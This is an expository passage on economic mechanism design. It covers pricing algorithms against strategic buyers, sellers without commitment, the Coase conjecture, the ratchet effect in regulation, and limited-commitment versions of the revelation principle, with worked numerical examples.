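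A discount factor of 0.9 does not by itself deter the buyer from holding out for a lower price. In the repeated sale, no buyer with that discount factor accepted a price of 0.5 if a single refusal lowered it permanently to 0.25.

The seller can prevent this by keeping the price at 0.5 for several rounds after a refusal. To a buyer with value 0.8, accepting from the start is worth 10 × 0.3 = 3. If she has to wait six rounds for the lower price, refusing is worth only 2.9, so she accepts at once. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay would have to be 61 rounds. The delay also reduces the seller's revenue, because a buyer whose value is below 0.5 buys nothing in the meantime. If the buyer did not discount at all, the delay needed would grow in proportion to the length of the relationship.

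Amin and colleagues use a simpler algorithm, which starts at a price of 1, lowers it by a small percentage after each refusal, and keeps it fixed once the buyer accepts. Small cuts give her little reason to wait for the next one, but they also mean more rounds without a sale before the price reaches her value. With the best size of cut, regret is at most proportional to D√T.

The table shows this algorithm applied to a buyer with value 0.5 over 10,000 rounds, where the price falls by about 1 per cent after each refusal. A seller who knew the buyer's value would earn 5,000.

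| Buyer's discount factor | Rounds she refuses | Price she accepts | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 0.493 | 4,899 |
| 0.9 | 79 | 0.456 | 4,520 |
| 0.99 | 139 | 0.251 | 2,473 |
| 0.999 | 310 | 0.046 | 443 |

The most patient buyer gives up about 230 more rounds than the second most impatient buyer, and in return she pays a tenth of the price in the remaining 9,690 rounds.

The seller can also set prices at random for a while before using what it has learned. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) explains that this limits how often a buyer will lie. Refusing a price below her value, or accepting one above it, costs her the difference. If prices are uniform between 0 and 1, only about one in fifty falls within 0.01 of her value, so most lies are costly. An impatient buyer will accept such a loss only if the benefit comes soon.

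### Smaller losses

In 2014, Mehryar Mohri and Andrés Muñoz Medina reduced regret from the order of √T to log T × log log T, for a fixed discount factor below 1, with an algorithm that repeats a price after the buyer refuses it. Drutsa's *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (2017) describes algorithms with regret proportional to log log T. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000, while log log T is about 4.3 with logarithms to base 2.

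One of Drutsa's algorithms starts with a low price, raises it when the buyer's choices show that she will pay more, and never lowers it, so she can't gain a discount by refusing. Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton showed in 2003 that posted prices cannot do better than log log T, even against a buyer who ignores the future. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019) extends the problem to several bidders with fixed values, where the seller learns what minimum bids to set.

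In 2026, Zuo showed that a seller can avoid even this slow growth by offering a menu in each round. In the simplest case, the buyer thinks only about the current round. The seller lets her choose any probability a of getting the unit, for a payment of a²/2. Her utility av − a²/2 is largest at a = v, so her first choice reveals her value exactly. With a posted price, she can only accept or reject, and the seller loses the whole sale each time she rejects.

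A buyer who thinks ahead would not reveal her value so readily. Zuo's algorithm for such a buyer narrows down the range in which her value lies by offering her two options at a time. Suppose the seller already knows that her value is between 0.5 and 1. The algorithm offers her the unit for certain at 0.625, or a 50% chance of it for a payment of 0.25. An honest buyer chooses the first option if her value is above 0.75 and the second if it is below. A buyer with a value of 0.6 therefore pays 0.25, whereas she would refuse a posted price of 0.75 and pay nothing.

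The seller repeats each menu for a phase long enough that the buyer would lose more by lying than she could gain later. It then halves the range and offers a new menu. As the range narrows, the seller loses less in each round, and the phases lengthen slowly enough that its total loss is at most proportional to D, however large T is. This matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

For a buyer with a fixed discount factor below 1, the loss per round therefore goes to zero. With uniform values, a seller who does not discount can earn almost 1/2 per round over a long relationship, twice as much as by posting the static optimum in every round. The seller does not have to lend to the buyer or know the distribution in advance. The buyer still gets a rent, mostly in the early rounds, which matter most to her because she discounts later ones.

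Zuo also shows that these learning algorithms are equivalent to direct mechanisms for a single buyer. The revelation principle turns any announced algorithm into a direct mechanism. Conversely, for any direct mechanism that the buyer is always willing to continue, there is a sequence of menus that earns the seller at least as much. The seller therefore gains nothing by asking the buyer for her value instead of inferring it from her choices.

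## The repeated sale when the seller cannot commit

The learning algorithms in the last section work because the seller announces them in advance and cannot depart from them. A seller who cannot commit chooses each day's price that day, using what the buyer's earlier choices have revealed. A buyer who expects this may refuse a price below her value to make her value seem low. By the averaging argument, the seller cannot gain from being unable to commit. How much it loses depends on how long the relationship lasts and which promises it can still make.

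### Two days

Suppose again that the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and that she wants a fresh unit on each of two days, without discounting. A committed seller charges 1/2 on both days and earns 0.5 on average. Without commitment, the buyer has no reason to believe that the price will still be 1/2 on the second day if she refuses on the first, because the seller would then want to cut it.

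Devanur and colleagues solve this game for its *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side's plan is best for it after every possible history, and the seller updates its beliefs about the buyer by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

To find the equilibrium, suppose that buyers accept the first price, p, if their values are at least some t ≥ 1/2, and refuse otherwise. After a purchase, the seller knows that the value is between t and 1, so the best second price is t. After a refusal, the value is uniform between 0 and t, so the best second price is t/2. A buyer with a value of exactly t gains t − p if she accepts, because the second price then leaves her nothing. If she refuses, she gains t − t/2 on the second day. She must be indifferent, so p = t/2.

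Buyers with values above t pay t/2 and then t, while those with values between t/2 and t pay t/2 once. Revenue is therefore

(3t/2)(1 − t) + (t/2)(t/2) = 3t/2 − 5t²/4,

which is largest at t = 0.6. The seller charges 0.3 on the first day, and buyers with values above 0.6 accept. The second price is 0.6 after a purchase and 0.3 after a refusal. The seller earns 0.45.

Buyers with values between 0.3 and 0.6 refuse a price below their value, but they lose nothing, because they get the same price the next day. Suppose instead that everyone with a value above 0.3 accepted on the first day. A refusal would then show that the buyer's value is below 0.3, and the seller would lower the second price to 0.15. A buyer with a value of 0.4 would gain 0.25 by refusing and only 0.1 by accepting. So in equilibrium, enough buyers with values above 0.3 refuse to keep a refusal from lowering the price.

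A higher first-day price does not help the seller. Buyers accept it only if their value is at least twice the price, so nobody would accept a price of 1/2, and the seller would earn only 0.25, all on the second day.

The buyer gains more than the seller loses. Her expected total rent over the two days rises from 0.25 to 0.325, because the first unit is cheaper and because a buyer with a value between 0.3 and 0.5 now gets a unit on the second day.

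The analysis so far assumes a buyer who thinks ahead. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) adds naive buyers, who accept any price up to their value and ignore the future. If every buyer is naive, the seller starts at 4/7, keeps that price after a purchase and halves it after a refusal. The seller then earns 0.571, more than a committed seller can earn from buyers who think ahead. But having some naive buyers can reduce the seller's revenue. When about 63 per cent of buyers think ahead, the seller earns about 0.436, compared with 0.45 when all of them do. This is because a forward-looking buyer who refuses can be mistaken for a naive buyer with a low value, which makes refusing more attractive.

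### Longer relationships

Devanur and colleagues prove that, for any continuous distribution of values that starts at zero, once there are three or more days there is no longer an equilibrium in which the buyer follows a fixed cutoff each day and nobody randomises. If a buyer at the first day's cutoff accepts, she gains only from that day's unit, since every later price will be at least her value. If she refuses, she can buy on both of the next two days at prices below her value, the first of them no higher than the price she refused. She is therefore not indifferent between accepting and refusing, as a buyer at the cutoff must be, so no such cutoff exists.

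An example with two values shows why the seller learns so little in a long relationship. Suppose the buyer's value is 1 or 3, there is no discounting, and k days remain after today. A buyer with value 3 who reveals it by accepting a price p gains 3 − p today, but then pays 3 on every later day and gains nothing more. If refusing convinces the seller that her value is 1, she pays 1 on every later day and gains 2k in total. She therefore accepts only if 3 − p is at least 2k. With one day left after today, p can be at most 1. With two days left, p can be at most −1, so the seller would have to pay her to take the unit. A buyer with value 1 would then take the money too, so accepting would reveal nothing.

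Hart and Tirole's *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (1988) studies a buyer with two possible values, and Klaus Schmidt (1993) extends the analysis to any discrete distribution. As Devanur and colleagues report, these papers show that in every equilibrium the seller charges the lowest possible value on all but the last few days, and the number of these final days does not grow with the length of the relationship. If values of 1 and 3 are equally likely, the seller earns about 1 per day instead of the 1.5 it would earn with commitment. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the lowest value is zero, so revenue over n days stays below a fixed limit however large n is, while a committed seller earns n/4.

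Discounting weakens the buyer's motive to hide her value, but only if she is quite impatient. If the relationship never ends, all later days together are worth δ/(1 − δ) times as much as today, so they are worth at least as much as today when δ is 1/2 or more. In that case, there is an equilibrium in which the seller never learns anything and charges the lowest possible value every day. All buyers refuse any higher price, because a buyer who accepted one would face very high prices afterwards. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the seller charges 0 every day.

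Patel and colleagues argue that this prediction is fragile. If there is any chance that the buyer is naive, the seller can earn something by posting a positive price, so it will not give the unit away forever. They construct a different equilibrium in which the buyer's value is 1, 10 or 20 with equal probability, δ = 2/3, and very few buyers are naive. The seller first charges 2, and among the forward-looking buyers only those with value 20 accept. They pay 10 per day from then on, and everyone else pays 1. A buyer with value 20 is just willing to accept, since accepting and rejecting are both worth 38 to her. The seller earns about 8.7, compared with 3 in the equilibrium without learning and 20 with commitment.

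Under mild conditions on the equilibrium and the distribution, naive buyers guarantee the seller at least a share δ(1 − δ) of what it could earn from forward-looking buyers with commitment. That share is 22 per cent in the example but only 1 per cent when δ is 0.99, so the guarantee is weak when both sides are very patient. The equilibrium in the example is also an equilibrium without naive buyers. The model then has both a good and a bad outcome for the seller, and economists disagree about which is more natural to predict.

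### A promise not to raise the price

Devanur and colleagues also study a seller whose only possible promise is not to raise the price, as telephone companies promise in long-term contracts. Once the buyer has bought at some price, the seller can never charge her a higher one.

Over two days, the promise changes only the timing of the buyer's payments. The seller charges 0.45 on the first day, and buyers with values above 0.6 accept. They pay 0.45 again on the second day, for the same total of 0.9 as before. Those who refuse are offered a price of 0.3 on the second day. The seller again earns 0.45 on average.

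Over a longer relationship the promise is valuable, because a buyer who accepts no longer gives up all her later gains. If Rₙ is the seller's revenue over n days, then R₁ = 1/4 and

Rₙ = (1 + 2Rₙ₋₁)²/[4(1 + Rₙ₋₁)].

Revenue grows roughly like the square root of n/2, so it no longer stays below a fixed limit.

| Days | First price | Lowest value that accepts it | Revenue with the promise | Revenue with full commitment |
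|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 6.2 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 21.4 | 250 |

The seller still earns far less than it would with full commitment, because it can't promise not to lower the price. In a relationship of 1,000 days, its first price is 0.04, and almost everyone refuses because they expect the price to fall further.

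### The Coase conjecture

Ronald Coase described the same problem in 1972 for a seller of a durable good. Once the keenest buyers have bought, the seller gains by lowering the price for those who remain. Buyers foresee this and wait. According to the *Coase conjecture*, if the seller can change its price very often, buyers lose so little by waiting that the opening price falls almost to the lowest price the seller would accept. The seller loses its monopoly power because it competes with its own future offers.

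Devanur and colleagues show that, when there is no last day, the repeated sale with a promise not to raise the price is closely linked to the durable-good sale. Once a buyer accepts p, she pays p every day from then on. Her first purchase is therefore like buying a durable good worth v/(1 − δ) at a price of p/(1 − δ). Every cutoff equilibrium without randomisation in the durable-good sale has a counterpart in the repeated sale, with revenue and rent multiplied by 1/(1 − δ).

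In the early 1980s, Nancy Stokey, and Joel Sobel and Ichiro Takahashi, solved the durable-good sale for uniform values. In their equilibrium, the seller always charges the same fraction of the highest value it still considers possible. The first price is

√(1 − δ)/[1 + √(1 − δ)],

and revenue is half of this. If δ is 0.9, the seller opens at 0.24 and earns 0.12, about half of the 0.25 it could earn with commitment. If δ is 0.99, it opens at 0.09 and earns 0.045. In the repeated sale, that corresponds to 4.5 instead of 25.

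A deadline helps the seller a little, because the seller can't cut the price after the last period. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that with 200 periods and the same δ of 0.99, a seller without commitment opens at a price of 0.115 and earns 0.058.

The Coase conjecture does not hold in every equilibrium. Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere showed in 1989 that when both sides are patient enough, a seller facing uniform values can earn almost anything between zero and the commitment revenue of 0.25. To earn close to 0.25, the seller starts with a price near 1/2 and lowers it so slowly that most buyers with values above 1/2 prefer to buy early. If the seller cuts the price faster, buyers expect it to behave from then on as Coase predicted. The seller keeps to the slow path to protect its reputation, much as the agenda-setter did in the last part of the veto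 example.

Even a limited commitment about future prices can raise revenue substantially. Suppose the seller chooses a fraction at the start and commits to charging that fraction of the highest remaining value in every period. In the equilibrium above, the seller also charged a fixed fraction but was free to change it. Devanur and colleagues find that a very patient seller bound by this rule opens at a price of 0.586 and earns about 69 per cent of the commitment revenue.

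Hart and Tirole draw another link between the repeated sale and the Coase conjecture by comparing a series of short contracts with a long-term contract that the parties can renegotiate. The long-term contract protects a buyer who has revealed a high value, but the two sides can still agree on a lower price later. The outcome under the best renegotiable contract is close to that of a durable-good seller who cannot commit.

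### The ratchet effect

A regulator that cannot commit faces the same difficulty. A firm is reluctant to do well today if the regulator will then demand more of it tomorrow, which is known as the ratchet effect. Laffont and Tirole cite a description of factory workers on piece rates, who fear that management will cut the rate if they produce much more than usual.

In the earlier example, a firm has a unit cost of 2 (type L) or 4 (type H), and the efficient outputs are 8 and 6 units. Suppose the regulator can set terms for only one period at a time, and the firm can quit after the first. If the regulator learns the firm's type in period 1, it will pay only the firm's costs in period 2. As when the regulator could revise type H's output, a type L firm that poses as type H earns a profit of 8 in period 1 and 12 in period 2, worth 14 in total with δ = 1/2. But an honest type L firm earns no profit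 in period 2, so the regulator must give it the whole 14 in period 1 by paying 30 for its 8 units. A type H firm would lose 2 by taking these terms, so the regulator can still separate the types.

If δ is 0.9, posing as type H is worth 18.8 to a type L firm, so the regulator has to pay it 34.8 in period 1. A type H firm can then pose as type L, produce the 8 units at a cost of 32, keep the remaining 2.8 and quit.

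To prevent this, the regulator must move the two outputs further apart. Per unit of cost difference, a type L firm gains type H's first-period output plus 6δ by posing as type H, and a type H firm incurs an extra cost equal to type L's output by posing as type L. Both types report truthfully only if the two outputs differ by at least 6δ. The cost difference cancels out, so this gap is needed even if the unit costs are 3.9 and 4. With a continuous range of costs, outputs cannot differ this much between every pair of neighbouring types.

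Laffont and Tirole prove that with a continuous range of types, no first-period scheme can separate them all. In their model, a firm's type b is what each period's project would cost without any effort. Effort e lowers the cost to b − e and causes the firm disutility ψ(e), which rises faster as effort increases. The regulator can observe only the final cost, which it reimburses, and it makes an extra payment. Effort is efficient when one more unit of it causes one unit of disutility.

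Suppose a first-period scheme separated all types, so that each final cost revealed the firm's b. In period 2, the regulator would require the efficient effort and pay just enough to cover its disutility, leaving the firm no profit. A firm could then lie by imitating a type with a higher or lower b.

- It could imitate a slightly less efficient type, b + x, in period 1. In period 2, the regulator would set a target that the firm could reach with x less effort than the efficient level. This would save it about x, worth δx in period 1.
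- It could imitate a slightly more efficient type, b − x. The regulator's target in period 2 would then be too demanding, and the firm would quit with a profit of zero, exactly what it gets by being honest.

Let D be the rate at which the firm's first-period profit changes as it imitates less efficient types, starting from its own. The first lie changes its total profit by about (D + δ)x, so the firm will be honest only if D ≤ −δ. The second lie changes its profit by about −Dx, so the firm will be honest only if D ≥ 0. These conditions cannot both hold if δ is positive.

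To complete the proof, Laffont and Tirole check that D exists. Adding the incentive conditions for any two types shows that less efficient types must have higher final costs and receive lower payments. Because the cost and payment schedules each move in only one direction, they have a well-defined slope at almost every point, and the contradiction requires only one such point.

In a one-period model, a small lie of this kind has almost no effect on profit, because an honest firm is already at its best choice. Here the lie also improves the firm's terms in the next period, and that gain is not negligible. Some types must therefore choose the same cost in period 1. Laffont and Tirole find that if the range of types is narrow, a scheme with a large amount of such *pooling* is optimal for the regulator, even when the best one-period contract would separate every type.

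### A fair regulator

The proof depends on the firm's right to quit. Baron and Besanko's 1987 paper on commitment and fairness proposes that the firm agree not to quit, in return for a promise that the regulator's later terms will let a firm of the revealed type at least break even. This is much weaker than full commitment, because the regulator can still use what it learns.

Under this arrangement, a firm that imitates a slightly more efficient type has to stay in period 2 and make about x more effort than is efficient, which lowers its payoff by δx in period-1 terms. The second condition in the proof becomes D ≥ −δ. Both conditions hold if D equals −δ, so a scheme can now separate the types.

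In the two-type example with δ = 0.9, a type H firm that took the 34.8 would have to deliver another 8 units in period 2 for a payment of 16. It would lose 16 on them, worth 14.4 in period 1, so it no longer wants to pose as type L. The regulator can keep the first-period outputs at 8 and 4 and earns 37.1, compared with 38 under full commitment. Without the arrangement, it could separate the types only by moving those outputs to about 8.7 and 3.3, and would earn 36.9. Type L's rent is also higher with the arrangement, at 18.8 instead of 17.4. Baron and Besanko give an example in which both the firm and the regulator prefer fairness to a policy that is feasible without commitment.

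### Honest reports and hidden reports

Without commitment, the revelation principle fails because the designer can use an honest report against the agent. The designer can still get honest reports, but may have to pay the agent too much for them.

Suppose the buyer's value is 3 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 1, and there are two days without discounting. A seller who can commit charges 3 each day and earns 4.5 on average. Now suppose the seller cannot commit, but asks the buyer her value on the first day and she always tells the truth. The seller then charges exactly that value on the second day. It sells nothing on the first day to a buyer who reports 1. A buyer with value 3 could report 1 and gain 2 on the second day, so the seller can charge her at most 1 on the first day for her to report truthfully. The seller earns 3.25 on average.

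The seller does better if the buyer sometimes lies. It offers the first unit at 3 to a buyer who reports 3, and nothing to a buyer who reports 1. Suppose a buyer with value 3 reports 1 one time in six. One-third of the buyers who report 1 then have value 3, so the seller would earn 1 on average from them on the second day whether it charged 1 or 3, and it is willing to charge 3. A buyer with value 3 gains nothing from either report, so she is willing to lie one time in six. The seller earns 4.125 on average over the two days.

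Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz gave the first general analysis of this problem in 2001. *Informed-Principal Problem in Mechanisms with Limited Commitment* (Kwon, 2019) summarises their result, which covers a single agent and a finite number of periods. A designer looking for the best mechanism can still use the agent's possible types as the messages, but cannot assume that she always reports truthfully. This makes the problem much harder, because the designer has to work out how often each type lies and what to believe after each report.

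Doval and Skreta (2020), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, restore honest reporting by hiding the report from the designer, who can commit to this period's mechanism but not to the next one. The agent reports her type privately to the mechanism, which produces an outcome for the current period and a public signal. The designer sees only these two outputs.

In the example, the buyer now always tells the truth, and the mechanism randomises. If she reports 3, the mechanism sells her the unit at 3 with probability 5/6 and signals that her value is certainly 3. With probability 1/6 it sells her nothing and sends the same signal as for a buyer who reports 1, after which the seller believes that her value is 3 with probability 1/3. The seller's beliefs, the outcomes and the revenue of 4.125 are the same as before.

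Doval and Skreta prove that the signal never needs to contain more than a belief about the agent's type. Together with a public random draw in each period, such mechanisms can reproduce every equilibrium outcome of any other system of messages, even if the relationship never ends. The agent always takes part and reports truthfully, and the designer's belief always matches the signal. To find the best mechanism, a designer has to satisfy four kinds of constraint:

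- The agent is willing to participate.
- She has no reason to lie.
- The beliefs that the mechanism produces, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the designer's original belief. In the example, a belief of 1 with probability 5/8 and a belief of 1/3 with probability 3/8 average out to 3/4.
- The designer's choice of mechanism in each later period is the best one given its belief at that time.

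The designer must not be able to look up the hidden report afterwards. It could ask the agent to repeat her report, but Doval and Skreta show that it could not get this information in a way that affects the outcomes. Her past reports matter to her only through the public signals and outcomes, so she is indifferent about how she answers.

In their two-period example, a seller who can hide the report may do better by rationing a durable good than by posting prices. Rationing leaves some buyers who would pay the first price without the good. They remain in the market, so the seller has less reason to cut the price in period 2. Earlier work by Skreta found posted prices to be optimal when the seller sees the buyer's messages. Doval and Skreta's *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good* (2020) studies a setting with no last period and a buyer with two possible values, and finds that posted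 prices are optimal even when the seller may hide the report. These prices change over time because the seller learns something from each refusal, whereas a committed seller's price stays constant.

### When the commitment outcome survives

A seller of a durable good who can commit charges 1/2. This price leaves half of the buyers without the object, so the seller is tempted to lower it later. The temptation disappears if the best mechanism under commitment serves everyone at once.

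*Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (Li, 2025) studies such a case, in which a data broker sells consumer profiles to a producer with private costs, who uses them to charge each consumer a different price. Under Li's assumptions, the best menu offers a suitable dataset to every type of producer. If the broker can offer a full menu in each period, the producer picks from it immediately, and the broker gets the commitment payoff at any discount factor.

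The result changes if the broker can offer only one dataset at one price in each period, because it then has to separate the types over time. In one equilibrium, it immediately sells to everyone at a low price. If both sides are patient enough, other equilibria give the broker any payoff between the one from that sale and the commitment payoff. Li attributes this range to two features of data. Extra profiles cost the broker nothing, and the producer can ignore those it does not need, so several datasets are equally efficient for the same producer. The broker can therefore vary its later offers without losing efficiency, and those offers affect what other types will accept now. If instead higher quality is costly to provide and each type has a single efficient quality, the equilibrium is essentially unique, and very patient parties trade almost immediately.

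Selling many goods can also substitute for commitment. Whitmeyer (2026), in *More Goods Means More Commitment*, considers a seller who offers bundles of durable goods to one buyer and sets new terms in every period. Suppose each good is worth 1 or 3 to the buyer with equal probability, independently of the others. A seller with many goods who could commit would be able to sell them all as a bundle for almost 2 per good, because the buyer's average value is nearly certain to be close to 2.

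Suppose the seller cannot commit, and the buyer expects to pay only about 1 per good next period. If δ is 0.99, she would pay about 1.01 per good for the whole bundle today to avoid the wait. With many goods, this amount is nearly the same whatever her individual values are. The seller can therefore charge slightly more than 1 today and still be almost certain to sell, so the low price cannot be an equilibrium. Whitmeyer proves that revenue per good approaches 2 if the number of goods grows faster than 1/(1 − δ). Revenue per good instead falls to 1 if the parties become patient exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, or if they are very patient and negotiate over each good separately.

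A seller can also give up the information it would be tempted to use. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a pharmacist who sells the same product to a customer every day and would like to base the price on past purchases. If the pharmacist forgets those purchases, the price can't depend on them, so the customer has no reason to skip a purchase to get a lower price later. With values uniform between 0 and 1, the pharmacist then charges 1/2 every day, as a committed seller would. A requirement to charge several buyers the same price has a similar effect, because the seller can't tailor the price to what one buyer has revealed. Devanur and colleagues cite later work by Immorlica and others in which a seller under this requirement earns a constant fraction of the revenue it would earn with commitment.

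In some relationships, the designer keeps to the committed plan because it would lose too much later if it departed. Kwon gives conditions for this with several agents whose types are correlated and keep changing. After every history, continuing with the plan must be worth at least as much to the designer as any new mechanism it could offer.

Commitment power may be of little use if the agent can't tell that the designer has it. In *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless*, a 2026 paper on contracting, the designer can commit to part of an outcome, but only the designer knows the extent of this power. The result is the same as if the designer had the least commitment power that the agent considers possible.
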